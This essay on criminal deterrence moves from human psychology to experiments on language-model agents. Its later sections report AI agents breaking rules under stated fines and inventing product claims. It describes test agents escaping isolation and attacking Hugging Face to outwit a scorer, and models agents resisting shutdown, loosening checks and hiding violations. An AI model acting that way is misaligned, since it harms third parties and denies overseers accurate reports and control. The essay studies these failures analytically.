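When a person commits a crime today and is sentenced next year, the punishment falls, in a sense, on someone else. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's life is a series of overlapping selves, each connected to the next by memories, intentions and character, and that these connections weaken with time. Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues (2015), in *Friends with My Future Self*, use this idea to explain short-sighted crime. If a young man feels no closer to himself at 40 than to a stranger, he has little reason to give up anything for that later self. In the rational-choice model, his indifference would look like steep discounting of the future.

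Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, had raised the same possibility as an objection. He wrote that if today's self and tomorrow's were really different people, today's would have no more interest in tomorrow's fate than in anybody else's. Parfit's view also makes it unclear why it would be just to punish a man for something that a barely connected earlier self did. Deterrence depends on the connection in the other direction, since the earlier self has to care, at the time of the crime, what will happen to the later one.

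Van Gelder, Hershfield and Nordgren (2013), in *Vividness of the future self predicts delinquency*, tried to strengthen people's connection to their future selves in two experiments. In the first, young adults wrote a letter to themselves either 20 years or three months in the future. They then read about temptations, such as a chance to buy a cheap stolen computer, and said what they would do. The 20-year group chose the crime less often. The three-month letter was a sensible comparison because arrests, when they happen, usually come within three months of the crime, so both groups had reason to think about consequences.

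In the second experiment, participants wearing virtual-reality headsets looked into a mirror and saw either their present face or a version aged by software. They all then took a quiz, which the researchers had rigged so that nobody could honestly win the cash prize. Those who had seen the older face cheated less.

Greater concern about future punishment can't explain this result, because cheating on the quiz carried no penalty that would reach anyone 20 years later. Van Gelder, Luciano and colleagues acknowledge that cheating had no obvious bad consequences for the cheater. Perhaps the aged face made people think about the sort of person they wanted to become, which would be a moral effect rather than deterrence.

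Their own study was about real misbehaviour. They recruited 133 Dutch pupils, about 17 years old on average, to exchange daily Facebook messages with an avatar for a week. The avatar represented the pupil 15 years older at one school and the pupil's present self at the other. Only the pupils who messaged their older selves reported less delinquency afterwards, and the fall was linked to picturing their future selves more vividly. However, each school received only one version, so anything else that happened at either school that week could have caused the difference. Only 65 per cent of the pupils completed the study.

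The evidence for convicted offenders is weaker still. In *Interaction with the future self in virtual reality reduces self-defeating behavior*, Van Gelder, Cornet and colleagues (2022) studied 24 men, most of them on probation, with an average age of about 24. In virtual reality, each man sat at a table opposite a version of himself ten years older and switched between the two bodies. As his present self, he sorted cards with statements such as "I have debts" according to whether they applied to him. As his older self, he judged whether those habits were good for him and recorded advice, which he then heard as his present self.

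A week later, the 21 men still taking part reported an average of 2.8 out of nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the previous seven days, compared with 3.3 before. Despite the study's title, this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.07, even on a one-tailed test, which counts only changes in the expected direction). The share who had drunk alcohol fell from 52 to 29 per cent, and the share who had spent more than they meant to fell from 71 to 52 per cent. The other seven behaviours, which included violence, theft and damaging property, did not change significantly. With nine tests, one or two apparent improvements could easily be due to chance.

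The study also had no randomised comparison group. Van Gelder and colleagues later surveyed 23 other offenders twice, a week apart and without the virtual reality, and found no significant change. This makes it less likely that answering the questionnaire a second time was enough to lower the scores. But the second group differed from the first and started with a lower average of 2.3 kinds of harmful behaviour. The men whose picture of their future self became clearer tended to improve more. With so few men and no random assignment, this could mean that those already trying to change also found it easier to imagine the future.

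The same lead researcher has since run a much better test. Van Gelder, Tettero and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self Using Virtual Reality*, randomly assigned 321 first-year university students to three equal groups. All the students set personal goals. One group also met their future selves in virtual reality, another did so through a smartphone app, and the third received nothing more. After three weeks, both future-self groups could picture their future selves more vividly, felt more connected to them and felt more positive about them, with moderate improvements of 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations. But self-defeating behaviour did not change in either group, during the three weeks or over the next six months.

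These students were mostly women studying education or psychology, and they probably had little delinquency to give up, so the trial does not rule out an effect on young offenders. But it shows that people can come to identify more with their later selves without behaving differently, which is a reason to doubt the explanation offered for the earlier results. A weak connection with the later self may still explain why offenders discount the future steeply. No experiment has yet shown that strengthening this connection makes a threat of punishment deter people more.

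A person's connection to his later self also matters less when punishment comes soon. To be deterred by a night in jail tomorrow, he needs to care only about himself tomorrow, while the last years of a 20-year sentence would be served by an older self he may find hard to imagine. If so, the programmes with short, prompt penalties depend much less on people's concern for their later selves than California's three-strikes law does.

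### Obeying without a threat

Many people obey the law when nobody could catch them. Tyler attributes this to legitimacy, the belief that an authority is entitled to make rules and that one therefore has a duty to obey them. In his account, this belief depends mostly on procedure, and less on whether decisions go in people's favour. People want a chance to give their side of the case, neutral decisions that are explained to them, and officials who treat them with respect and care about their needs.

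Tyler argues that legitimacy influences compliance more than deterrence does. It also costs less, since people who feel obliged to obey don't need watching, and it makes people more willing to report crimes and serve on juries. This is his own theory, however, and a link between respect for the police and obedience doesn't show how much crime would fall if the police became fairer. Respect may come more easily to people who rarely break the law than to people the police have often stopped.

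Unlike a threat, a duty to obey doesn't depend on being caught. Tyler warns that the two can conflict. Psychologists and economists have argued that rewards and punishments can weaken a person's own reasons for behaving well, an effect economists call crowding out. Tyler also describes a spiral in which leaders who expect too much from force alienate a community, lose its cooperation and then see no alternative to harsher penalties. He thinks authorities may be able to avoid this by applying force through fair procedures.

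Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000) is the usual example of crowding out. They studied ten daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children when parents arrived late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of ten shekels, then about three dollars, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness at those six rose to roughly twice its earlier level, while the other four saw no such rise. When the centres dropped the fine about three months later, parents went on arriving late.

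One interpretation is that parents had felt guilty about making teachers stay late, and that the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. On this view, the guilt did not return when the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that fits ordinary deterrence theory. Before the fine, parents didn't know what the centre would do if they kept arriving late, and some may have feared that it would refuse to look after their child. They would have learned from the small fine that the worst consequence was three dollars, and remembered this after the fine ended.

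Detection was almost certain in this study, because the teacher was standing there when the parent arrived, but certainty didn't help when the penalty was so small. The study can't show that fines in general backfire, since a fine of 500 shekels would presumably have brought most parents in on time, whatever it did to their sense of duty. The narrower lesson is that a weak penalty can do worse than none if people were already behaving well out of obligation or fear of a vaguer but worse consequence.

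### What each mechanism requires

For a threat to work, it has to matter to the person, and the thought of it has to influence what he does. It matters to him if he cares about what he would lose and about the later self who would lose it. The thought of it can influence his choice through fear or calculation.

| Mechanism | What the person needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | A belief that punishment may follow has to produce dread, at the moment of choice | He judges the risk correctly but feels nothing, or the feeling has worn off |
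| Future stakes | Something he values, which punishment would take away and which he would otherwise expect to keep | He has nothing to lose, or expects to lose it anyway |
| The later self | Concern now for the person who will bear the punishment | The punishment is so distant that it seems to fall on a stranger |

A person doesn't need all three to be deterred. An accountant who feels no fear may turn down a fraud because he has worked out that it would end his career. A penalty that arrives within hours can deter someone who cares little about his later self. But a threat won't deter someone who doesn't mind the consequence, or someone who never thinks of the threat, however much he has to lose.

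A person may also want to protect something beyond his own life. A man who expects to die next month has little to fear from a ten-year sentence, but he may still hold back from a crime that would disgrace his children.

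## Experiments that threaten language models with penalties

Researchers have begun to test whether threats of punishment also work on language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions as well as produce text, for example by placing orders or running software. Companies give their agents rules to follow, so it matters to them whether an agent obeys a rule more often when it comes with a penalty.

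### Penalties in training and stated threats

Developers have long used penalties to train language models, but unlike deterrents, these penalties can work without the model expecting them. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, a model attempts many tasks and a person or program scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that low-scoring behaviour becomes less likely. Suppose a purchasing agent picks a forbidden supplier in half of its attempts and loses ten points each time. After enough adjustments, it may pick that supplier only once in a hundred attempts, even if it never knew about the penalty.

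In training, the counterpart of certainty is how often the scorer detects violations, and the counterpart of severity is the size of the penalty. If the scorer detects only one violation in ten, and each of the other nine earns a point, violations lose points on average only if the penalty is more than nine points. This calculation resembles Becker's, but it describes how the algorithm changes the model's weights, whatever penalty the model predicts.

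A stated threat is a sentence in the prompt, the text a model receives before it responds. Telling an AI purchasing agent that its company will pay a $5,000 fine for using a certain supplier does not change the model's weights. If the agent then avoids the supplier because of the threat, the effect resembles general deterrence. A penalty in training is closer to specific deterrence because it follows the act. But training can remove the tendency to break the rule, while a burglar who leaves prison still has to decide whether another burglary is worth the risk.

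A model's response to a threat also depends on its earlier training. Models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including a great deal about fines and people who try to avoid them. When a model obeys after reading about a fine, its choice alone doesn't show whether it is weighing the fine or continuing the text the way such texts usually go.

### A fine for using the wrong supplier

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested how twelve language models responded to stated fines. Each model acted as a purchasing agent for an invented company, with instructions to find good value and keep costs down. An employee asked it which of five suppliers to use for printer toner. The prompt also mentioned a state regulation that, for purchases over $1,000, favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest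 uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost at least $2,400 more. The certified suppliers were also slower and had worse reviews.

The regulation came in three wordings: a command to use certified suppliers, a neutral notice that the regulation existed, and a notice that compliance was optional. Okamoto and colleagues paired each wording with either one of three fines or no mention of enforcement.

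| Stated chance that an audit catches the purchase | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely but possible" | $2,400 | $480 |
| "Possible" | $4,800 | $2,400 |
| "Likely" | $7,200 | $5,760 |

The last column uses the researchers' guesses of 20, 50 and 80 per cent for the three phrases. The models never saw these percentages. If the guesses are right, a buyer who cared only about money would break the rule under the small fine, be indifferent under the medium one and obey under the large one.

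Across all these combinations, the least compliant model chose a certified supplier 43.5 per cent of the time and the most compliant 89.5 per cent. The next table gives the results for six of the models in four of the combinations.

| Model | Command, no fine | Command, small fine | Neutral notice, no fine | Optional, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
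| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 18% |

Adding a small, unlikely fine to a firm command made Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 much less obedient. Okamoto and colleagues write in their introduction that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models, but in their results five of the twelve stayed at 100 per cent compliance when the small fine accompanied a command. Four others fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. Each figure comes from at most 25 trials, so those falls could be due to chance, as could the 21-point fall in GLM 4.7 Flash.

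The effect was more common when the regulation was only a neutral notice. The small fine then lowered compliance in half of the models, from 60 to 8 per cent in Grok 4.1 Fast and from 93 to 40 per cent in Kimi K2.5. A firm command apparently prevents the effect in some models but not others.

Okamoto and colleagues compare this to the Israeli daycare centres, where a small fine seemed to replace an obligation with a price. But the sentence that introduced the fine also said that an audit was unlikely to catch the purchase. A model that reads only the rule has no reason to think enforcement is weak, so the low chance of being caught may have caused the result. Mentioning only the fine or only the odds would separate these explanations.

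Okamoto and colleagues also tried different names for the penalty. With the medium fine and a neutral notice, Gemini 3 Flash complied 64 per cent of the time when the prompt called the penalty a "fine" and 28 per cent when it called it a "charge". They read this as evidence that commercial language makes a penalty feel like a price. However, "surcharge", which is at least as commercial as "charge", produced 60 per cent compliance.

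### Did the models weigh the cost?

When the fine was large and likely, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance returned to 100 per cent under a firm command, as one would expect of Becker's offender, but was only 18 per cent when the prompt called compliance optional. The expected fine was far more than the $2,400 saving in both cases, so a model that was minimising cost should have chosen a certified supplier either way.

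A test with a board policy supports the same conclusion. The policy required departments to minimise costs, and not to let fines override this if the expected fine was less than the extra cost of complying. The large fine didn't meet that condition, because the expected fine was $5,760 and the extra cost of complying was $2,400. But Gemini 3 Flash and four other models chose certified suppliers in at most 4 per cent of trials, whatever the fine. They seem to have responded to the apparent permission to break the rule rather than to the arithmetic.

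News of actual enforcement had a large effect. With the small fine and a neutral notice, Grok 4.1 Fast complied in 8 per cent of trials. This rose to 92 per cent when the employee added that another office had just been audited and had paid a $4,800 fine. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance rose from 12 to 80 per cent. This resembles the finding that people respond to enforcement they can see, but the employee also mentioned a larger fine and said that the legal department wanted staff to keep it in mind. News that another office had escaped an audit clearly reduced compliance in only two models.

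The models also responded to pressure that didn't involve a fine. When the prompt replaced the regulation with complaints from local groups about companies that used uncertified suppliers, the models chose certified suppliers 94 per cent of the time on average, compared with 69 per cent for the neutral notice without a fine. People, too, often respond more to informal sanctions than to legal ones, though in this experiment the bad publicity would have affected the company rather than the model.

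The employer would have paid the fine, which limits what we can learn about deterrence from this experiment. An employee who breaks such a rule may worry about his job as well as his employer's money, but the agent stood to lose nothing. Okamoto and colleagues tested whether a model protects its employer from a penalty, not whether a threat to the model itself would change its behaviour. In 96 per cent of the violations they classified, the model mentioned the rule or its enforcement in its reply, so it had not overlooked the threat. But the reasons a model states may not be what produced its choice.

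### A test that could rank certainty and severity

The study can't show whether certainty or severity matters more, because the likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine rose together. Either increase could explain why compliance recovered under the large fine.

A better design would vary the certainty and severity of punishment separately and state the chances as numbers. It would also need larger fines, because the small fine of $2,400 only equals the saving from breaking the rule. Even a certain audit would not make obeying cheaper. The table shows three conditions for the same choice of suppliers.

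| Chance of a fine | Fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $12,000 | $2,400 |
| 40% | $12,000 | $4,800 |
| 20% | $24,000 | $4,800 |

Doubling the chance of a fine raises the expected fine by the same amount as doubling its size, as in Friesen's experiment with human participants. If a model complies more often when the chance doubles than when the fine doubles, certainty has the larger effect. If it complies equally often, the two changes are interchangeable, as in Bentham's arithmetic. Researchers would need many more than 25 trials for each condition, because when compliance is near 50 per cent, 25 trials leave a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way. With 400 trials, the margin falls to about five points.

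Each threat should also come with a command, a neutral notice and an optional rule, since wording mattered so much in the first study. Varying the fine's due date would also test swiftness. Even with these changes, finding that the chance of a fine and its size matter equally would not show that models differ from people, because a fine that a company pays at once, like a laboratory fine, involves no long delay and no arrest.

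### Punishment in a game about sharing

People often become more generous when others can punish selfishness. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group gains but the contributor loses 0.6. In the version with punishment, players see each other's contributions and can then pay one token to take three from another player.

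In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens. In six sizes of the model Qwen 2.5, contributions were instead 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. The largest model gave 8.01 tokens without punishment and 7.50 with it.

This may not be a failure of deterrence, because the models may not have known about the threat. Teo prints the prompts that asked the models how much to contribute, and these don't mention that other players can punish them. At best, the models could have noticed lower earnings in earlier rounds without knowing why. Human participants normally know the rules before they decide.

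The models also often punished the wrong players. At three of the six model sizes, players who gave more received more punishment, so a player who foresaw this would have had a reason to give less. Only the largest model clearly punished those who gave less. Renaming the punishment "fee", "deduction" or "points" had no consistent effect, which is another reason to be cautious about the difference between "fine" and "charge" in Gemini 3 Flash.

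Other models do seem to take punishment into account when they are told about it. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which AI agents could join a group that punished free-riders or one that did not. Agents based on GPT-4o joined the group with punishment and cooperated. Models with extra training in reasoning systematically chose the group without punishment and exploited it. They may have been avoiding the threat of punishment, the cost of punishing others, or both.

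Yehia and colleagues' simulation of traffic offences can't show whether certainty of punishment deters language models, because the prompts instruct the agents to rate detection as more likely when a police officer is close. An agent that behaves better near an officer may just be following that instruction.

### Sellers with a reputation to lose

An experiment can also penalize an agent partway through its task, so that the agent makes its next decision after an actual loss as well as a warning. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models act as sellers in a simulated online market, writing product listings over several rounds. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive claims. Even when instructed to be honest, models under competitive pressure invented features in 63 to 80 per cent of their listings.

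The market operator couldn't check the claims, so it lowered a seller's star rating in response to complaints, and sellers with lower ratings sold less. It ignored complaints below the level that an honest seller would receive by mistake. Stigler's argument about convicting innocent people applies here. If honest sellers' ratings also fell, telling the truth would protect a seller less.

Yang and colleagues treated certainty and severity separately when they designed the penalty. They assumed that buyers trust highly rated sellers and examine their claims less closely, so these sellers' false claims are less likely to lead to complaints. They therefore made the penalty for the same excess of complaints about 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with the lowest rating. This follows Bentham's rule that a less certain punishment must be more severe. The researchers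 built this trade-off into the market but did not test whether the models responded equally to certainty and severity.

The sellers restrained themselves when a short note after each fall in their rating reminded them to watch their reputation and sales, and to reconsider anything that might have reduced either. A seller went on inventing features when the researchers kept its rating high whatever it wrote, but did so much less when inventing features reduced its sales. Describing the rating system in the prompt did not lead sellers to reason in the same way about correcting their behaviour.

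Yang and colleagues describe this as self-interest rather than obedience. They also tested a placebo note with the same timing, and report that the extra prompt to reflect did not by itself explain the change. But the model could still learn from the real note where to look for the cause of its losses, and they acknowledge that a model might never connect a lost sale with its own false claim. The result therefore shows that a loss together with a well-timed reminder can change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the loss alone would have been enough. Hawaii's HOPE programme left a similar uncertainty because it included a personal warning from a judge.

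### An expected audit and the attack on Hugging Face

AI agents that expect their work to be checked can also do something worse than the cheating the check is meant to catch. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research group METR with Redwood Research, examines an incident from July of that year. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could exploit known software flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of them, intending to keep them isolated. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

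Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. These agents found a way to produce the correct answer without doing the task, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they got it and disqualify them. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, the version OpenAI was using did not make that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

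Graber (2026) built a mathematical model of the agents' decision to attack in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*. In the model, an agent that was confident the scorer would check its work had a reason to attack, because attacking might let it change the record or make its answer look legitimate. The perceived risk of being shut down and given a score of zero was a reason not to attack.

In Graber's model, an agent attacks once its confidence in an audit passes a threshold. The threshold is higher if attacking seems more dangerous, and lower if an attack can do more to alter the record. Leaving aside any benefit to other agents, suppose an attacker is as likely to fix its record in the next hour as to be shut down. The agent then attacks if it thinks an audit is more than 50 per cent likely. If shutdown is three times as likely as fixing the record, the threshold rises to 75 per cent.

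The hazard matters less to an agent that is sure it will be audited, because it already expects to fail and has no score to lose. Beccaria made the same point about people facing severe penalties. Stigler's idea of marginal deterrence also applies, because the agents expected a score of zero for cheating and could score no lower for attacking another company.

The incident therefore involved two kinds of certainty. A higher chance of an audit may discourage an agent from cheating, but once it has cheated, the audit gives it a reason to tamper with the evidence. A higher chance of being caught tampering gives it a reason not to. During the attack, that chance was very low. According to Graber, nobody shut down any agent for taking part, and OpenAI's monitoring raised no alert until 19 July, about a week after the activity had died down. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its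 agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

Telling agents that nobody will check their work would remove the motive to attack in Graber's model, but it would also defeat the purpose of the test. Graber prefers to keep the records where agents can't alter them. An attack then carries risk but no benefit, however confident an agent is that an audit will follow. Graber admits that this is close to true by definition, because the model includes no other reason to attack.

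Graber fitted this model to one event, and nobody measured how likely the agents thought an audit was or how dangerous they thought it was to attack. The simplest version got the total number of attackers and the time of the main surge about right. It didn't reproduce the 32 hours before the surge, when only about 22 per cent of the agents present were attacking, or the later rise to more than 90 per cent. Graber then allowed agents to have different beliefs and added the discoveries that made the attack easier. These changes improve the account of this incident, but only another incident could test them. The model also doesn't explain how a few agents made those discoveries.

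METR's account supports the main facts, including the false belief about the scorer, but it has limits too. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on analysis by AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, at least one agent decided not to take part after reasoning that the activity was malicious, a motive that Graber's model does not include.

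## Whether a trained AI system could fear a penalty or have a future to protect

The AI purchasing agents risked only their employer's money, so their behaviour doesn't show whether a penalty aimed at an AI system itself could deter it. That depends on a condition most people meet without anyone having to check. A simple formula, made up here for illustration, brings it out:

effect of the threat = p × L × w

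The deterrent effect of a penalty on an AI system can be modelled as p × L × w, where p is the system's estimate of the chance of the penalty, L is the size of the loss, and w is how much the system cares about the loss, meaning only how heavily it counts in the system's choices. Suppose a system faces a 20 per cent chance of losing $10,000 from an account in its own name. If w is 1, the threat weighs as much in its choice as a certain loss of $2,000. Doubling either the chance or the amount raises that to $4,000. If w is zero, the threat has no effect whatever the chance or amount, and it makes no sense to ask whether certainty or severity matters more.

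Criminologists can usually assume that people give weight to a penalty, because nearly everyone minds losing money or going to prison. For an AI system, this has to be established, and the weight may differ from one penalty to another. An agent instructed to save its company money may give weight to a fine on the company but none to its own deletion.

### Choosing to avoid a described pain

Fear can deter people who aren't calculating anything, so a system that felt fear might need little else to be deterred. An early experiment tested something simpler, whether language models act as if pain mattered. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, gave nine models a game in which the player picks 1, 2 or 3, receives that many points and tries to get as many as possible. They told the models that picking 3 would also bring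 a momentary feeling of pain. Picking 2 was painless, so a model could avoid the pain by giving up one point. They rated the pain from 1 to 10 in one version of the prompt and used eight descriptions, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", in another. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, every model picked 3 in all 50 trials.

With the numbered scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the pain was mild and mostly avoided 3 above some threshold. The switch was sharpest in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.06, enough to reduce a 50 per cent chance to about 6 per cent. Three other models became less likely to pick 3 as the pain increased but showed no clear switch. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

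When pain was described verbally, the models' choices seem to have depended on particular words as well as on how much pain the words describe. Command R+ avoided severe pain but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78 per cent of trials with "extremely intense" pain, but in only 8 per cent with "excruciating" pain. Pleasure affected some of the models less than pain did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, gave up a point to avoid strong pain but never to gain pleasure.

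The models were only given a sentence about pain, and nobody could inflict any. Keeling and colleagues say that the experiment is not a test of sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. They borrowed the design from research showing that animals will put up with more cold to reach better food. Researchers treat even that result as inconclusive, although the cold is real and the animal's nervous system resembles ours. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of people avoiding pain, and could reproduce the pattern without feeling anything. Keeling and colleagues conclude, more modestly, that some models may represent in some detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people.

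Researchers disagree about whether a language model could feel anything. Keeling and colleagues cite Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy, who hold that sensations come from physiological states that language models don't have. They also cite an open letter whose signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Karl Friston, said it was no longer science fiction to imagine AI systems with feelings.

The experiment shows that describing a penalty can change a model's choice, and that a bigger penalty can change it more. But the pain was always certain, so the experiment can't show whether certainty or severity deters more. It also can't show fear, which in people is a state that comes between believing in a danger and acting on the belief. To look for something similar in a model, researchers would have to find an internal state that grows stronger when a threat appears, then alter it to see whether the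 choice changes. Keeling and colleagues recorded only the answers, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

### Nothing to lose by default

A threat can also work without fear if its target has something to lose. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that AI agents do. The law controls human agents, such as company directors and brokers, partly by threatening their money, freedom and reputation. Kolt points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would affect them. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that a legal penalty will deter a robot only if someone encodes its cost in the algorithm, which in the formula means that w stays at zero until a designer raises it.

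That requirement is too strict for language models. Nobody wrote the cost of a fine into the purchasing agents, but news of a fine at another office made some of them far more obedient. An instruction to keep costs down and what the model had learned from human writing were apparently enough to make it give some weight to the employer's money. Kolt's doubt still applies to penalties on the agent itself.

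Kolt also thinks threats often address the wrong problem. A chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense has the wrong motive, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case probably lacks competence. A harsher penalty won't prevent an error that the agent doesn't recognise.

DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, distinguishes predicting a consequence from bearing it. Suppose an agent has to fix a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could get the program to finish by loosening a numerical check, but this would hide a fault in the physics. The agent may foresee this and loosen the check anyway if its developers have rewarded it for finishing jobs. A human scientist would know that the shortcut could damage his career. Engineers can retrain the agent, restrict its tools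 or shut it down, but DeBardeleben regards these as repairs to a machine rather than sanctions, because the agent had no career or professional standing at stake.

This describes most AI systems now in use fairly well. However, people can be deterred by consequences they won't bear themselves, as when a dying man holds back to spare his children disgrace. An AI system with no personal future might likewise be deterred if it gives weight to something a penalty would damage.

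### A penalty as a cost

In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) argue that some AI systems already fit this description. Their example is a trading program whose only goal is profit. It may discover that manipulating the market is profitable, for instance by misleading other traders with orders it plans to cancel. If nobody who built or used the program intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it, no human is criminally responsible. It also makes no sense to blame the program, because it lacks the moral capacities that criminal law requires.

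Most legal writers treat this as a problem about blame, but Nerantzi and Sartor treat it as one about deterrence, which they think the law can solve separately. They call such a program a *machina economica*, after the *homo economicus* of economic theory. It chooses the action with the highest expected value, so a sanction that lowers the value of manipulation will deter the program whether or not it deserves punishment. Critics of the economic theory of crime object that people are not so rational, and that it is wrong to use a person as a mere instrument for deterring crime. Nerantzi and Sartor reply that neither objection applies to AI agents, because they are designed to be rational optimisers and have no moral rights.

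Suppose a trading program that maximizes expected profit could earn £100,000 by manipulating the market, with a 5 per cent chance of a £1.5 million fine that counts against its profits. The expected fine is £75,000, so it manipulates the market. Doubling either the chance or the size of the fine would raise the expected fine to £150,000 and deter the program equally well. The program behaves like Becker's risk-neutral offender, for whom certainty has no advantage over severity. The reasons for expecting certainty to matter more to people, such as impatience or the shame of arrest, would apply to the program only if its designers had built in something equivalent.

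But the argument holds only if the calculation includes the fine. If the bank pays the fine a year later from another budget and never deducts it from the program's record of profits, w is zero and the fine does nothing to stop the program.

It also fits a purpose-built trading program better than an agent based on a language model, which has no explicit formula for profit. Some of the purchasing agents acted on apparent permission to break the rule rather than on the arithmetic, so the objection about rationality, which Nerantzi and Sartor dismiss, applies to some machines.

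The Max Planck Institute's *ai crime* project proposes that developers build an "AI deterrence formula" into their agents in advance. It holds that the agents themselves cannot be punished, and would reserve punishment for people who leave the formula out or delegate carelessly. The legal threat would then fall on humans, who certainly have something to lose. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* also favours law aimed at people. It accepts that punishing AI could produce general deterrence, but concludes that this would not justify the drawbacks and radical legal changes. It prefers modest changes to existing criminal law and perhaps wider civil liability.

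### Goals as something to lose

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that law aimed at people won't be enough. They imagine a shop worker who commits murder in a legal system where courts can punish only his employer. The company may have had no way of knowing what he planned, while he could have prevented the murder by not committing it. Similarly, the people who deploy an AI agent often can't predict or check each of its decisions, and much of what they are paying for is not having to watch it.

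Arbel and colleagues argue that incentives work on any agent that has goals, conscious or not. An agent organising a poetry reading, for example, will look for another venue if one is too expensive. A legal sanction is the same kind of obstacle, so a competent agent won't break a rule if doing so would, on balance, set back its goal. Arbel and colleagues also point out that even *E. coli* bacteria change course as the nutrients and toxins around them change.

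An AI agent that doesn't value money in itself can still need it to achieve a goal, for example to hire a hall. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose a new kind of company that humans would own and AI agents would run. The company would hold its own money and computing power, and the agents would need both to achieve their goals, so paying damages would make those goals harder to achieve.

The reply works only while the goal lasts. If an agent's goal is to book a hall by Friday, a fine in March does nothing to set that goal back. Swiftness could matter far more for a system with short tasks than it seems to for people, because w drops to zero after the deadline instead of shrinking a little every year. The penalty in the simulated market came in time because the sellers lost sales while they still had rounds left to play.

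The penalty also has to reach the agent whose goal it is meant to obstruct, which is harder when a system can run as many copies. Arbel and colleagues offer little direct evidence that AI agents respond to legal incentives. They have built an online simulation that doubtful readers can try, but it is no substitute for a controlled experiment.

### Hiding instead of obeying

Any system with enough at stake to be deterred also has a reason to escape the penalty. Kolt warns that agents designed to value their own freedom could resist being shut down, and shutdown is one of the main ways to stop them from doing harm. Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, points out that an agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else, which is the problem that the law on human agents exists to solve.

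DeBardeleben raises the same objection and adds that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might conceal defects to keep its authority. Leaving that interest out of the design may not prevent this, because a system can't achieve any goal once it is switched off. In simulated tests, some models have taken harmful steps to avoid being shut down.

Caring about a penalty can make a system's behaviour worse before it makes it better. Suppose a system gains 3 units by breaking a rule, and the company catches 40 per cent of open violations. The system can give up 1 unit to hide the violation, which reduces its chance of being caught to 10 per cent. Obeying the rule leaves it with no gain or loss.

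| Weight of the penalty (L × w) | Value of breaking the rule openly | Value of breaking it and hiding | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Breaks the rule openly |
| 10 | −1.0 | 1.0 | Breaks the rule and hides it |
| 30 | −9.0 | −1.0 | Obeys |

A system that gives the penalty very little weight breaks the rule openly, so engineers have a fair chance of noticing and correcting it. A system that gives it somewhat more weight still breaks the rule but hides it. The system obeys only when the penalty's weight exceeds 20 units, though 7.5 units would be enough if it couldn't hide.

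The company can do better by looking harder for hidden violations. If it caught 30 per cent of them instead of 10, the system in the middle row would obey without any increase in the penalty. DeBardeleben writes that, in general, sanctions must be reliable and must not give the system new reasons to evade control, a condition he calls demanding.

The attack on Hugging Face suggests that evasion doesn't require any wish to survive, since the agents involved stood to lose a score. So designers can't prevent evasion just by making an agent indifferent to its own future, because the agent can still have a reason to evade any penalty that threatens one of its goals.

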